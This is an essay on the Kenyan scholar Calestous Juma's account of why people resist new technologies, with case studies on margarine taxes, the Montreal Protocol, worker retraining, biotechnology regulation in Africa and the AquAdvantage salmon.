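# Calestous Juma on governing new technologies

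## Who Calestous Juma was and why he thought people resist new technologies

Calestous Juma (1953–2017) was a Kenyan scholar of science and technology policy who taught at the Harvard Kennedy School. His last book, *Innovation and Its Enemies* (2016), is a history of public fights over new technologies, from coffee to genetically modified salmon. Juma thought most of those fights were about who stood to lose, and that governments could address them by involving the public, spreading the gains, keeping regulation flexible and taking good scientific advice. The book mentions artificial intelligence as one of several emerging fields, but Juma died in December 2017, before today's AI systems existed.

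### Career

Juma grew up in Port Victoria, a remote fishing village on the Kenyan shore of Lake Victoria. He taught science in Mombasa and then became the first full-time science correspondent of the *Daily Nation*, a Nairobi newspaper, according to the New York Times obituary by Hassan (2018), *Calestous Juma, 64, Dies; Sought Innovation in African Agriculture*. In 1987 he earned a doctorate at the University of Sussex, whose Science Policy Research Unit had a lasting influence on him. His work had "an evolutionary flavour" from then on, Clark writes in *Royal Society Biographical Memoir*. He studied how technologies and institutions (laws, agencies, markets, professions) shape each other as they change.

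In 1988 he founded the African Centre for Technology Studies in Nairobi, which the Encyclopaedia Africana describes as the continent's first think tank on science and technology policy. Its research fed into Kenya's industrial property law. In 1995 he became the first executive secretary of the UN Convention on Biological Diversity, a treaty signed in 1992. He left in 1998. Aerni (2017) writes in *In Memory of Calestous Juma* that he left because he was frustrated with donor countries, mostly European ones. Under the treaty, they were supposed to promote developing countries' access to the benefits of biotechnology, but Juma thought they were using it to keep genetically modified crops out. Aerni was a former colleague and admirer of Juma, so this account reflects Juma's side of the dispute.

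Juma joined Harvard in 1999. He also advised the African Union and co-chaired its panel on emerging technologies, according to The Conversation's profile of him. He got the idea for his book on why people resist new technologies while watching international negotiations over genetically modified crops in the late 1990s, according to ISAAA's *Calestous Juma's New Book Explains Why Humans Resist Tech Innovations like Biotech* (2016). He also took a side in the dispute over these crops.

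### The book and its debt to Schumpeter

Juma spent sixteen years on *Innovation and Its Enemies*. Its nine case studies cover coffee, the printing of the Koran, margarine, farm mechanisation, alternating current, mechanical refrigeration, recorded sound, transgenic crops (crops with genes inserted from other organisms) and the AquAdvantage salmon. He launched the book at a conference of the society named after Joseph Schumpeter, the Austrian economist from whom he took his framework.

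Schumpeter used the term "creative destruction" for the way new products and methods displace old ones. Juma was more interested in the destruction, and in the incumbents it threatens, which are the firms, professions, institutions or rulers whose position rests on the existing technology. Incumbents can include people who sell nothing, such as religious leaders. Juma told the World Academy of Sciences, for its *Innovation and Its Enemies*, that coffee houses in the Middle East drew people away from mosques as places to meet and talk, and that religious leaders began to argue that coffee intoxicated people much as wine did.

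### Loss as the main source of resistance

One of Juma's early projects illustrates the argument. He helped design a cooking stove for developing countries that used a clay lining instead of a metal cylinder to save fuel. Hassan reports two complaints: the stove made less smoke, which let in more mosquitoes, and villagers worried that metalworkers would lose their jobs. These complaints were reasonable and had little to do with the stove being new. A later model used both metal and clay.

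In an interview with Spooner, in *When people become innovation's greatest threats*, Juma said that people oppose a technology because they "resist loss", which can be a loss of income, identity, worldview or power. He said that neither novelty nor ignorance explains the opposition.

These losses don't always occur together, as the Ottoman Empire's restrictions on printing show. The empire forbade the printing of the Koran for nearly 400 years. Printing threatened both the livelihood of scribes and calligraphers and the rulers' monopoly over religious knowledge, on which their authority depended. From 1727 the rulers allowed presses to print non-religious texts, but still not the Koran. They did so even though calligraphers marched on the seat of government with their inkstands and pencils in coffins. Juma concludes in his essay *Innovation and Its Discontents*, which Khaosod English republished,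 that protecting jobs was not the main motive for the ban.

Juma thought people resist a new technology because of *perceived* loss, meaning what they expect to lose from it. On page 11 of the book, in a passage that a review on the Technology Liberation Front blog quotes, he writes that this expectation is "not necessarily" based on concrete evidence. A perceived loss can still be real, and the horse breeders who campaigned against tractors were right about what was coming. But people act before the evidence is in, and they lean towards caution because a possible loss weighs more with them than a gain of the same size.

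People object most to a new technology when they expect its risks soon and its benefits much later. They also object more when it seems likely to enrich a few while exposing everyone to its hazards than when its gains look widely shared. For that reason Juma expected fiercer controversies in unequal societies. He also traced many modern controversies to distrust of public and private institutions. People who have watched earlier gains go to others have grounds to expect the same again, and an agency's assurance of safety does little to reassure people who don't believe the agency.

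Juma sorted the objections themselves into four kinds, which the Belfer Center, his research centre at Harvard, set out in its announcement of the book, *Why important innovations stall; understanding obstacles to change is key to future* (2016):

- Intuition: disgust and alarm with deep evolutionary roots, as when people take a new food for a threat to health.
- Vested interests: the Luddites, English textile workers who broke machines in the early nineteenth century, are the standard example. Juma saw in them a clash of economic and moral outlooks, where popular memory has a simple hatred of change.
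- Intellectual arguments: philosophical objections to manipulating nature, say, or to robots as "dehumanizing".
- Psychological factors: the vaguest of the four. The announcement's only illustration is opposition to businesses that try to change how people think about health and nutrition. The book also discusses loss aversion and a bias towards the status quo.

The categories overlap, which matters because an incumbent with a vested interest can exploit other people's disgust. This partly answers an objection in the Cato Institute's review, whose reviewer found incumbents' motives clear enough but asked why so many people who would benefit from an innovation also oppose it. A consumer who believes that a cheap food causes sterility has a reason to refuse it, whoever started the story. Even so, Juma explains where such stories come from better than he explains why people believe them.

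### The case of American margarine

Margarine arrived in the United States in the 1870s as a cheap butter substitute made largely from beef fat. Manufacturers coloured it yellow, and some sellers passed it off as butter, so the dairymen had a fair grievance at first. Dewees (1939), in *State and Federal Legislation and Decisions Relating to Oleomargarine*, a survey for the US Department of Agriculture, quotes a Pennsylvania farm official from 1877 who wrote that margarine makers were welcome to charge the same price as butter if their product was as good. He objected only to their selling it "under our name".

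Early laws against fraud failed for lack of enforcement, and by May 1886 seven states had tried to ban margarine outright. Meanwhile, the dairy industry was running what Juma calls a misinformation campaign, claiming that margarine caused sterility, stunted growth and male baldness, and that it contained dead horses and "mad dogs". In 1886 Congress imposed a tax of two cents a pound on margarine, with annual fees of $600 for manufacturers, $480 for wholesalers and $48 for retailers. One Wisconsin congressman said openly that he meant to destroy the product by "taxing it out of existence".

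Colour became the main point of dispute. Five states required sellers to dye margarine pink. The Supreme Court struck down New Hampshire's version in 1898, reasoning that a condition which "will effectually prevent any sale" amounts to a ban. In 1902 Congress set the tax at ten cents a pound for yellow margarine and a quarter of a cent for uncoloured. The higher tax on yellow margarine was partly a measure against fraud, and supporters could defend it as one.

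The state taxes that began in 1929 are harder to defend in that way. Dewees notes that their supporters openly said the purpose was to protect dairying. Minnesota, a cattle state, exempted margarine that was at least 65 percent animal fat, provided that it contained no foreign oils. A lingering fear of diseased carcasses is unlikely to explain why the state favoured margarine high in animal fat. Most of the cotton states taxed margarine made with imported oils and exempted margarine made with cottonseed oil. In Washington and Wisconsin, which taxed all margarine at fifteen cents a pound, the number of licensed retailers of uncoloured margarine fell from 8,993 in 1927–28 to 14 in 1936–37. In states that taxed only imported ingredients, the number rose by about 60 percent.

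The health claims made a tax on margarine easier to justify to the people who bought it, who had more reason to accept a tax on a poison than one that shielded dairymen from a cheaper food. The dairy industry also pressed the president of Iowa State College to suppress a pamphlet supporting margarine's safety by Theodore Schultz, later a Nobel laureate, and his colleagues.

The end of the federal tax also fits Juma's diagnosis. According to the US House of Representatives' *Tax Reform with a Side of Margarine*, the coalition behind the tax weakened once manufacturers were using more farm crops. Midwestern delegations represented soybean growers as well as dairy farmers and no longer voted as a bloc. Congress repealed the tax in 1950, after a debate in which one member called it "definitely an economic fight". The Depression and wartime rationing had also made margarine more popular, but the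 House's account does not mention new evidence about its safety. Wisconsin was the last state to give up its restrictions, in 1967, according to the National Archives' *I Can't Believe It's Not Oleomargarine* (2015).

Juma's account of margarine is a little too simple about labelling. He counts labelling among the restrictions that helped the butter industry, and he warned that an appeal to the consumer's right to know can be a way to mark a product for rejection. Sometimes it is, but margarine labels also told shoppers what they were buying when some sellers were lying about it. The same rule could support honest trade and protect butter producers, and we can't tell which effect was larger from who lobbied for it.

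### Why better communication is not enough

Juma thought many public education programmes alienated the public because they assumed that people oppose new technologies out of ignorance, when the concerns often come from well-informed people. He told Spooner that scientific evidence can even intensify resistance if it does not address the underlying loss. A dairy farmer in 1886, for example, could have accepted all the evidence that margarine was safe and still wanted it taxed.

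In the book, Juma says he wants scientists to communicate better. But whether people lose out from a technology depends on who owns it, who gets training and who holds the patents, and institutions decide those things. Opponents also used institutions to resist new technologies. The dairy lobby relied on taxes, licence fees and colour rules, and the sultans relied on a ban. Juma therefore considered managing the tension between change and continuity "one of the most critical functions of government".

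Bates (2016), an economically liberal reviewer, thought this the wrong lesson. He argued that when political leaders try to manage change, they give interest groups more opportunity to seek favours, and he preferred independent public inquiries that test each group's claims. The margarine story supports him at least as well as it supports Juma, because elected legislators gave the dairy industry what it wanted for more than sixty years. Juma's answer was what he called inclusive innovation, giving likely losers a share in the new technology. Something like that happened by accident when margarine makers began using Midwestern soybeans.

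### What nine chosen cases can support

In a *Physics World* review titled *Of old habits and new ideas*, Popoola (2017) complained that Juma never explains why he picked these nine technologies. Most of the stories are American, and the contraceptive pill, an obvious candidate, is missing.

The more serious problem is that Juma chose cases in which people resisted. To learn what causes resistance, one would also want to study technologies that met little of it, such as the mobile phone in Africa, which he discussed elsewhere. The same problem affects his reply to Bates, who had asked whether attitudes to innovation had changed over the centuries. Juma answered that public responses had stayed much the same for 600 years because human beings had. Nine controversies can show that the tactics recur, but not how common such controversies were in 1600 compared with 2000.

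Most of the nine technologies also won acceptance. Transgenic crops and the salmon were still in dispute when the book came out, but few readers today would side against coffee or refrigeration, and hindsight makes the objectors look worse than they may have looked at the time. Juma knew that some innovations, such as asbestos and cigarettes, do great harm, but he worried that people judge every later technology by them, including those with good evidence of safety. He had also seen harm first-hand. The Nile perch, brought into Lake Victoria during his childhood to help the fishing industry, helped drive many of the lake's other fish to near-extinction. A chapter on asbestos would have been a harder test of his method, because there the fears were justified and the companies with the most to lose were the ones selling the hazard.

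The question of who gains also applies to advocates, including Juma. In 2014 he published a paper in favour of genetically modified crops without disclosing a connection to Monsanto, a company that sold them. Krantz (2015), in *Harvard Professor Failed To Disclose Connection*, reported from the company's emails that Monsanto had suggested the topic, a summary and a headline. Juma replied that Monsanto had not paid him, that he had drawn on his own earlier book, and that his views had not changed.

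## Public engagement and sharing the gains and losses of innovation

Juma's remedy for perceived loss was inclusive innovation, which he described in an interview with Thought Economics as engaging the wider society in sharing the risks and benefits of new technologies. He avoided the phrase "equitable innovation" because he thought equality was hard to achieve, and he denied that his idea was a form of socialism. He made the practical argument that people who are shut out of discussions about a technology's risks and benefits are unlikely to support it.

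Inclusion in this sense means that people help decide whether and how to use the technology, and that they share in what it produces. Either can happen without the other. For example, a company could hold years of public hearings and still keep all the profits, or a government could compensate people it never consulted.

### Five ways to share the results

*Why important innovations stall; understanding obstacles to change is key to future*, the Belfer Center's announcement of the book, lists five measures for sharing the results but barely explains them. Their purposes are fairly easy to infer. The first is training by public institutions in emerging fields, which helps workers whose old skills are losing value and gives a country its own specialists. Joint ventures give a local or established firm part ownership of the new business, so it takes some of the profit and learns how to make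 the product. Fair management of intellectual property means licence terms that poorer users and smaller firms can afford while the inventor still earns something.

The fourth measure is to divide markets so that others can use a technology for products that don't compete with its owner's. A seed company might keep its rights in maize, for example, while a public institute puts the same gene into cassava. The last is to adopt policies that support long-term technology partnerships, since a university or local manufacturer needs years to build its skills.

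Most of these measures help people who lack access to a technology, such as farmers, firms and researchers in poorer countries. Juma told Spooner that much of the African opposition to transgenic crops came from a deep feeling of exclusion, and that people rejected products developed without local input. The measures do less for people whose livelihood the technology destroys; a fairer patent licence, for example, would not have helped an Ottoman calligrapher.

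### Education and consultation

Inclusion also means giving people a say in decisions about technology. Juma held that people accept the risks of technologies more readily if they "have been part of the process of deciding on their use". But he was wary of the two usual ways of involving the public, education and consultation.

In the announcement, Juma calls public education critical to how fast and in what ways people adopt a technology. Yet he told Thought Economics that education cannot dispel the fear of loss, and may even have made people better at spotting what they stand to lose. Both statements can be true if education can correct a false belief about a hazard but can't remove a real threat to people's jobs, such as mechanical tea harvesting in Kenya.

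Juma wanted education to improve the quality and legitimacy of risk assessment, which is more ambitious than publicity. But the announcement gives the ultimate goal as managing risk perception and fostering trust, and an official with that goal might stop once people were calm. Adam Thierer, who reviewed the book for the Technology Liberation Front, asked how any amount of education could keep up with each new round of alarm if technology was advancing exponentially, as Juma believed.

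Juma told TWAS that activists often design public consultations around problems quite different from the ones the technology was meant to solve, while established industries use the debate to slow down competitors. He thought a discussion of genetically modified crops should include the farmers who would benefit, because otherwise governments hear only fearful voices. It should also include existing industries and other groups that expect to lose. He thought dialogue had limited value before anyone had used the product, and that showing the benefits of real products on the market mattered more than rebutting critics. In Africa, he had seen early fears about mobile phones and cancer wane as the benefits became more evident.

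This is sensible advice for anyone who wants people to adopt a technology, but it fits badly with giving them a say in the decision. If useful discussion starts only once the product is on sale, the main decision has already been made. A small trial would ease the problem if the organisers were willing to end it should people dislike the results. Juma complained, with some justification, that opponents had vandalised research facilities to stop such evidence from appearing.

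### Choosing a technology or accepting it

Andrew Stirling, who works at Juma's old research unit at Sussex, has a different idea of what participation is for. *Towards inclusive social appraisal* (Stirling, Hayes and Delborne, 2018) distinguishes three kinds of reason for involving the public. A substantive reason is that participation leads to better decisions. A normative reason is that citizens in a democracy have a right to influence decisions that affect them. An instrumental reason is that the organisers already have an aim and want the public's trust or acceptance, or someone to share the blame.

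Juma called the sharing of risks and benefits a "basic democratic principle", but most of his argument is instrumental. He recommended inclusion because people accept risks more readily when they have had a say, and because excluding people loses their support.

The consultations Juma wanted could be genuine, depending on whether participants can reject a technology or choose an alternative. Stirling and colleagues want a consultation to compare several ways of meeting the same need, a comparison that a technology with powerful backers could lose. If the need is better seeds, the alternatives to transgenic crops include marker selection (using genetic markers to guide ordinary breeding), breeding programmes that involve farmers, advice services and open-source seed sharing.

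Stirling and colleagues would also begin by asking whether the public agrees that there is a problem. They blame a failure at this stage for the immediate opposition to the company Oxitec's plan to release genetically engineered mosquitoes in the Florida Keys. Juma thought a consultation had gone wrong if it strayed from the problem the technology was built to solve, but Stirling and colleagues think that straying may be useful. In *Towards Innovation Democracy?*, Stirling (2014) argues that societies choose among different directions for innovation, each with its own winners and losers, rather than deciding only whether to proceed along a single path and how fast.

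The case of Juma's own cooking stove supports Stirling's point. The stove was meant to save fuel, but the villagers' complaints about mosquitoes and metalworkers' jobs were worth hearing.

An open comparison of this kind takes a lot of staff, materials and participants' time, and few people will take part if they doubt that it will affect the outcome. Researchers have still done this in Kenya, using structured workshops to assess genetically modified crops and a scoring method to compare modified maize with other options.

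None of this shows whether Juma was right that participation makes people readier to accept a risk. Stirling and colleagues argue that participation improves decisions, and sometimes the better decision is a refusal. Testing Juma's claim would require comparing communities that had a say with similar ones that had none.

### The exchange with Bates

Winton Bates doubted the value of both public engagement and policies to share the gains and losses of innovation. He argued that when governments look for citizens to consult, they pick spokespeople for consumer, environmental, industry and union groups, which will probably look after themselves at the expense of everyone else. He thought elected politicians represented the wider community better. He also said no policy could stop innovations that benefit most people from hurting some. In his view, public support really depends on a "bourgeois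 deal", a phrase he borrowed from the economic historian Deirdre McCloskey, in which people put up with displacement in exchange for rising living standards, as long as they expect the rise to continue.

Juma replied that inclusion and creative destruction are compatible, because much of the disruption comes from the business model. One of his two main examples was the mobile phone in Africa. People worried at first that it would be a toy for the rich, but cheap handsets and prepaid airtime made it affordable for the poor.

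Phones are a good example of spreading gains, but Bates had asked about losers. Juma replied that phones had displaced an incumbent technology. In his interview with Thought Economics, however, he said they were easy to adopt because they did not compete with incumbent practices. If the second account is closer to the truth, there weren't many losers to include.

Juma made a larger concession on tractors. In his essay for Khaosod English, he describes how breeders and traders of draught animals realised that engineers would improve the tractor faster than anyone could improve a horse. They stopped trying to block tractors and campaigned to keep a place for animals beside them. The Horse Association of America published leaflets calling the mule the only foolproof tractor ever built, and pointed out that horses reproduce whereas tractors depreciate. Juma told Bates that the proposal had come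 too late and that the tractor was simply superior. He admitted that inclusive innovation was not a viable option in many areas of technological change, but did not tell Bates how to identify those areas in advance.

### DuPont and the Montreal Protocol

Juma's other main example was the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty restricting chemicals that damage the ozone layer. He said the strategy included firms that stood to lose from the change, such as DuPont, in research on alternatives, and that an amendment promoted sharing new technologies with developing countries. Historians of the treaty give a less favorable account.

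DuPont was the world's largest maker of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in refrigerators, aerosol sprays and foams. In 1974, two chemists proposed that CFCs were destroying ozone. Maxwell and Briscoe (1997), in *There's Money in the Air*, describe how DuPont resisted regulation until 1986. It asked Congress and regulators to wait two or three years for better science, and a spokesman warned that industries connected with CFCs employed more than 200,000 Americans. DuPont spent some $70 million looking for substitutes in the late 1970s, according to Falkner (2005) in *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*. It dropped the research in the early 1980s, when the political pressure eased. The substitutes cost more, and customers would not pay extra while they could still buy CFCs.

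In 1985 British scientists discovered the ozone hole over Antarctica. DuPont's experts came to believe that strict American rules were inevitable unless the industry acted first, and in 1986 the company came out in favour of international limits. It also had a commercial motive, because CFCs had become a low-profit commodity and it expected substitutes to sell for five to ten times as much, with fewer competitors. But there would be no market for the substitutes unless governments restricted CFCs.

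So nobody had to invite DuPont into the research. Falkner notes that thirteen producers set up their own joint programmes to test substitutes for toxicity and environmental effects, and that the negotiating governments never seriously considered running research programmes themselves. Juma was right that a powerful incumbent ended up helping the new technology, but DuPont did so because of a threat of regulation combined with a prospect of profit, and he mentioned neither to Bates. Even then, DuPont did not get all the sales it had planned for, because electronics firms switched to water-based cleaning, or stopped cleaning their circuit boards altogether, before it could sell them a replacement.

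Sharing technology with developing countries went worse. In London in 1990, governments agreed to end CFC production by 2000 and to set up a Multilateral Fund to help poorer countries comply, but they rejected mandatory licensing, which India had wanted. India had also sought $1 billion for the fund, according to an opinion article in The Hindu, and Western countries offered $240 million for 1991–93, with more to follow. Down To Earth's *A case of myopia?* reports that an Indian company asked a multinational for the technology to make HFC-134a, a substitute refrigerant. The multinational quoted $25 million, though estimates put the real cost at no more than $8 million. Maxwell and Briscoe name small producers, especially those in developing countries, as the main losers from the treaty.

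The Montreal Protocol succeeded as environmental policy. Seidel and Ye (2015), in *Patents and the Role of the Multilateral Fund*, put the phase-out of ozone-depleting substances at 98 percent. But they wrote because developing countries had the same worries about patents and licence fees ahead of the next change of refrigerants. The protocol was Juma's own example, yet it did badly on fair management of intellectual property, one of his five measures.

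### Whether inclusion becomes a veto

Thierer complained that Juma wrote about inclusion in "abstract generalities" and never showed how it would avoid giving vested interests a veto over technologies they dislike. The ozone negotiations lend this some support, since DuPont's influence delayed the end of CFCs, though it did not prevent it. DuPont wanted twenty to thirty years for the transition, while the US Environmental Protection Agency was pushing for ten. The company eventually backed a treaty that required a 50 percent cut by 2000, which it preferred to stricter American law. Governments agreed to a full phase-out in 1990, after the evidence had grown stronger and DuPont had announced that it would stop making CFCs.

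Incumbents could gain a veto if they take part in decisions about a new technology, particularly if everyone must agree. A licence, a stake in a joint venture or retraining for their staff gives them no such power. Juma wanted both the likely winners and the likely losers in the debate, which leaves open who decides when they disagree. The independent inquiry that Bates favoured would be one solution, because interest groups could give evidence to it without having a vote.

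### What retraining did for displaced workers

Workers whose jobs disappear are the hardest people to include. In the essay that describes the horse traders, Juma warned that new technologies would displace some workers as they had displaced draught animals, and he said that likely losers must have "ample opportunity to benefit" from these technologies. Workers can retrain, but the question is how much retraining helps them.

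The United States has tried to share the gains from trade with workers who lost their jobs to foreign competition. Congress created Trade Adjustment Assistance in 1962 and rebuilt it in 1974. The programme paid for retraining and extended workers' unemployment benefits while they trained. Sharing the gains and losses of new technology involves much the same bargain, in which the country as a whole expects to gain and promises to help those who lose.

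Workers who receive such aid may differ from those who don't, which makes its effect hard to measure. Hyman (2018), in *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?*, addressed this problem by using differences between the investigators who reviewed applications for the Department of Labor. The department assigned each plant's application to an investigator, who decided whether imports or offshoring had caused the layoffs. Some investigators were more lenient than others, so two similar groups of workers from the same industry could have different chances of getting aid. Hyman linked the applications to Census Bureau earnings records for about 300,000 workers and compared their outcomes.

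Workers who took up the aid gave up roughly $10,000 in income while they trained. After ten years, they had earned about $50,000 more in total than similar workers who had not retrained. Higher wages accounted for a third of the gain, and the trainees were also more likely to be in work. In places with high unemployment, they were more likely to change industry and to move. But by the end of the ten years, they were no longer earning more per year than the other workers. Hyman found this decline only in states with short training courses, and suspects that the skills went out of date. Taking the programme's costs into account, he estimates an annual return of between zero and 9.1 percent, which he regards as a lower bound.

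The sample, drawn from 24 states and the District of Columbia, consisted mainly of workers from stand-alone rural factories who had earned less than $50,000 a year. The trainees were also compared with other people who had lost their jobs, so an extra $50,000 over ten years doesn't mean that they got back what the layoff had cost them. Bates's point that losers remain losers therefore still partly holds.

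A 2012 evaluation by the research firm Mathematica was much less favourable. It estimated that the programme cost society a net $53,802 per participant (Leibenluft, 2026, *Lessons from past trade adjustment policies to support displaced workers*). But Mathematica followed workers for only four years, and many of them finished training in the middle of the Great Recession. Hyman's method is more convincing, though he also found that the gain faded.

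Wage insurance may be better value. Under this part of the programme, the government paid workers over 50 some of the difference between their old wage and a lower new one. Leibenluft describes a study, also by Hyman and two colleagues, that compared workers just above and just below the age limit. The insurance raised earnings by $18,000 over four years and brought the government more revenue than it cost.

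More recent figures on retraining are also encouraging. *How Retrainable are AI-Exposed Workers?*, by Hyman, Lahey and colleagues, examined 1.9 million courses that a different federal programme paid for between 2012 and 2024. For people leaving occupations highly exposed to AI, the gain from training rose from about $1,000 a quarter before 2020 to $3,000 by 2022–24, mostly because they moved into less exposed work. The study compared them with similar workers who had received only help with their job search. This is weaker evidence than a comparison based on investigators' leniency, because people who choose to train may be more determined to begin with.

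The bigger failure of Trade Adjustment Assistance, which trade unions called "burial insurance", was that it did not reach most of the people it was meant to help. In its first six years, officials approved none of the 26 applications they received. Competition from China may have eliminated as many as two million American jobs in the early to mid-2000s, yet from 2004 to 2006 the programme covered only about 130,000 workers a year, and fewer than 50,000 a year started training.

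Juma's argument was also about resistance, and evidence on the programme gives it some support. Leibenluft cites Yotam Margalit's research on the 2004 election, which found that voters punished the governing party more for job losses caused by foreign competition than for other job losses. The effect was larger in places where officials had turned down more of the workers who applied for aid. Sung Eun Kim and Krzysztof Pelc found that counties with a record of successful applications were less likely to ask for tariff protection, but they found no such link for rejected applications. These findings are correlations, but they are consistent with what Juma would have predicted.

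Congress let the programme lapse in 2022. Leibenluft suggests that people who have already lost their jobs are badly placed to organise politically. In 1986, by contrast, DuPont had scientists, lobbyists and a trade association, and it got a treaty it could profit from.

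## Flexible regulation and scientific advice for governments

Juma wanted evidence-based regulation to deal with dangerous products, since giving likely losers a share in a technology does not make it safer. Under this approach, officials set rules and revise them as they learn about a product's risks and benefits. The advice in his book and in the policy reports he worked on fits together in a natural order, although he did not set it out as a procedure.

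### How to judge a new product

Regulators should start by separating hazard from risk. A hazard is something that can cause harm, while risk combines how likely the harm is with how bad it would be. A farmed fish that could crowd out wild fish is a hazard. The risk depends on whether it can escape its tank and survive, and on what it would then do to the wild fish.

Bates quotes Juma's complaint that regulators often fail to compare new products with the "existing production systems" they would replace, when the difference between the two "should form the basis of a regulatory decision". A crop engineered to resist insects may affect the environment, but so does spraying insecticide on an ordinary crop.

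Juma also wanted governments to consider the benefits people miss when a product is rejected. Officials easily overlook these losses, because the people who would have benefited seldom know it. The losses are also easy for advocates to exaggerate, since they can claim almost any benefit for a product that was never sold.

Finally, Juma thought the rules should be easy to change. He preferred flexible standards that let officials keep assessing a product's safety. On page 252 of his book, he writes that a legal framework for hazards should not consist of "rigid laws whose adoption needs to be guided by evidence of harm". The wording is awkward, but he probably meant that laws that are hard to change should wait for evidence of harm, whereas officials can apply standards sooner because they can revise them.

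### The precautionary principle

The main rival to this approach is the precautionary principle. Its moderate form holds that a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to delay protection against serious harm. Stronger versions require innovators to prove that their products are safe. Juma and Serageldin (2008) write in *Freedom to Innovate* that the European Union applies a strong version, treating genetically modified crops as potentially harmful until proven otherwise, while the United States presumes they are safe until proven harmful.

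The moderate version of the precautionary principle is hard to dispute. DuPont asked governments to wait for better science on CFCs, and a government that followed the principle would have refused. The European Environment Agency sees the principle as a way to prompt public debate about where innovation should go and to justify acting on early warnings.

Stirling (2016) defends the principle against the charge that it stifles innovation. He objects that "science-based" risk assessment assigns single probabilities to outcomes that experts only assume they have fully described. This objection also applies to Juma, because separating hazard from risk helps only if someone can estimate the likelihood and severity of the harm. With a new technology, they may be able to estimate neither.

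Supporters of evidence-based rules reply that precaution sets no limit on what regulators can require. *Risk appropriate science based innovation regulations* argues that the requirements for genetically modified products keep growing despite fifty years of accumulated knowledge about their safety. Strong precaution also considers only the dangers of the new product, so it can protect an older one that does more damage.

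In practice the two approaches overlap. The Cartagena Protocol is an agreement on trade in living modified organisms under the biodiversity treaty whose secretariat Juma once ran. It adopts a precautionary approach but also requires an importing country to base its decision on a scientific risk assessment. The country can refuse a shipment if the assessment does not settle its concerns.

### The African Union's biotechnology report

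*Freedom to Innovate* applies Juma's method to policy. He and Ismail Serageldin, of the Bibliotheca Alexandrina in Egypt, chaired the fourteen-member panel that produced it for the African Union. The panel recommended a co-evolutionary approach, in which governments develop safety rules alongside a technology. Governments had often written these rules only after a product was on sale.

The panel thought this would favour public safety, but wanted the rules to stay flexible and predictable so they would not hinder innovation "unless the balance of evidence points to possible harm". Possible harm is a low threshold, and a supporter of precaution could accept it. Flexibility and predictability also conflict, since a company can't plan around a standard that may change next year.

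The panel's most practical suggestion was that Africa's standards organisation could learn from the European Union. After failing to write detailed technical regulations for the whole continent, the EU put only "essential requirements" into binding law and left the details to voluntary standards. Manufacturers can show that they meet the law by following the standards. This approach shows how Juma's flexible standards might work, because experts can update the details without going back to a legislature.

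The panel also said regulators should judge each use of biotechnology separately, since an organism that stays in a laboratory needs different oversight from one that people eat. It criticised countries that applied the same import rules to both, and gave the example of Zimbabwe, which accepted genetically modified food aid only if it was milled. Zimbabwe is an odd example, because its rule did distinguish between uses. Nobody can plant flour, so milling removed the risk of the crop spreading while still letting people eat it.

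A bigger difficulty was that few African governments could regulate this way. South Africa had passed a law on genetically modified organisms in 1997 and Malawi in 2002, but Cameroon, Kenya and Uganda were still developing theirs. Many countries lacked accredited laboratories, and some agencies could not enforce the rules they had. Continuous assessment takes more staff and equipment than a simple ban. The panel therefore wanted Africa's regional economic communities to have trained experts who could advise member states, and it wanted common food and environmental standards across the continent.

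### Who should advise governments

Juma thought governments also needed better scientific advice. In 2005 a UN Millennium Project task force that he coordinated with the engineer Lee Yee-Cheong published *Innovation: Applying Knowledge in Development*. He said at the time that leaders increasingly needed science advisers to make use of emerging technologies. A later article by Juma and Lee, *Innovation*, credits the report with raising awareness of how much science and innovation matter to development.

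Juma and Serageldin wanted offices of science advice inside African presidencies, drawing on the work of scientific academies. One reason to put them there is that biotechnology falls under many ministries, including agriculture, trade, health and the environment. They also proposed an African Presidential Science and Innovation Council to oversee the African Union's plans for building scientific capacity. They also wanted the Pan-African Parliament, which then had only advisory powers, to have its own advisers, policy studies for its committee and the means to monitor new technologies.

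The African Union later set up the panel on emerging technologies that Juma co-chaired, but it is unclear whether the presidential council or the parliament's monitoring service was ever created.

Advisers inside a presidency can influence the leader directly, but they also depend on the leader's goodwill. In his book, Juma calls for "decisive leaders to champion the application of new technologies". An adviser to such a leader may find it hard to report that a technology the leader champions is unsafe.

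### The AquAdvantage salmon

The last case in Juma's book shows how an American regulator handled a new product over more than twenty years. The AquAdvantage salmon is an Atlantic salmon with a growth hormone gene from the Chinook salmon and a genetic switch from another fish, the ocean pout, that keeps the salmon producing the hormone all year. It reaches market size in 16 to 18 months, while an ordinary farmed salmon takes about three years. Its developer, AquaBounty, said it needed 25 percent less feed, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Genetically Engineered Salmon*.

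AquaBounty approached the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in 1993 and applied for approval in 1995. No law dealt specifically with engineered animals, so the FDA treated the inserted DNA as a new animal drug. It published no guidance for developers of such animals until 2009, the year AquaBounty submitted the last required study. American law presumes a new animal drug is unsafe until the FDA approves it, which is close to the strong precautionary rule that Juma and Serageldin attributed to Europe.

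In 2010 an advisory committee found no evidence that the inserted DNA harmed the fish, and judged the salmon similar to ordinary Atlantic salmon as food. It also considered the barriers to the fish escaping to be extensive. AquaBounty would produce eggs in Canada and raise the fish in tanks in the highlands of Panama. The fish would all be female, and nearly all would be sterile because AquaBounty would treat the eggs with pressure. The FDA published a draft environmental assessment in December 2012 and approved the salmon in November 2015.

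Politicians from Alaska, which supplies over 95 percent of America's commercial wild salmon, had been trying to stop it. Congressman Don Young said, "If I can keep this up long enough, I can break that company", a remark that Juma quotes in the book and the Cato Institute's review repeats. The two approved sites could produce only about 100 tonnes a year, while the country's supply was about 700,000 tonnes. But ordinary salmon farming had already driven down prices for Alaskan fishermen in the 1990s, so they had reason to worry about a cheaper farmed fish.

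A month after the approval, Congress passed a spending law that barred the salmon from sale until the FDA published labelling guidelines. Senator Lisa Murkowski of Alaska had introduced the provision, according to Morgan Lewis' *No more genetically engineered salmon in 2016 at least* (2016). The resulting import ban lasted three years and kept the company's eggs out of its new farm in Indiana, though Carvajal and Cormier (2016), in *Something Fishy in the Appropriations Act*, had thought its immediate effect would be negligible.

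Congress then made the Department of Agriculture responsible for labelling, which left the FDA unable to issue the guidelines that Congress had demanded. The FDA lifted the ban in March 2019, after the department issued its own rules. The commissioner explained in *Statement from FDA Commissioner Scott Gottlieb, M.D.* (2019) that the agency considered Congress's demand met.

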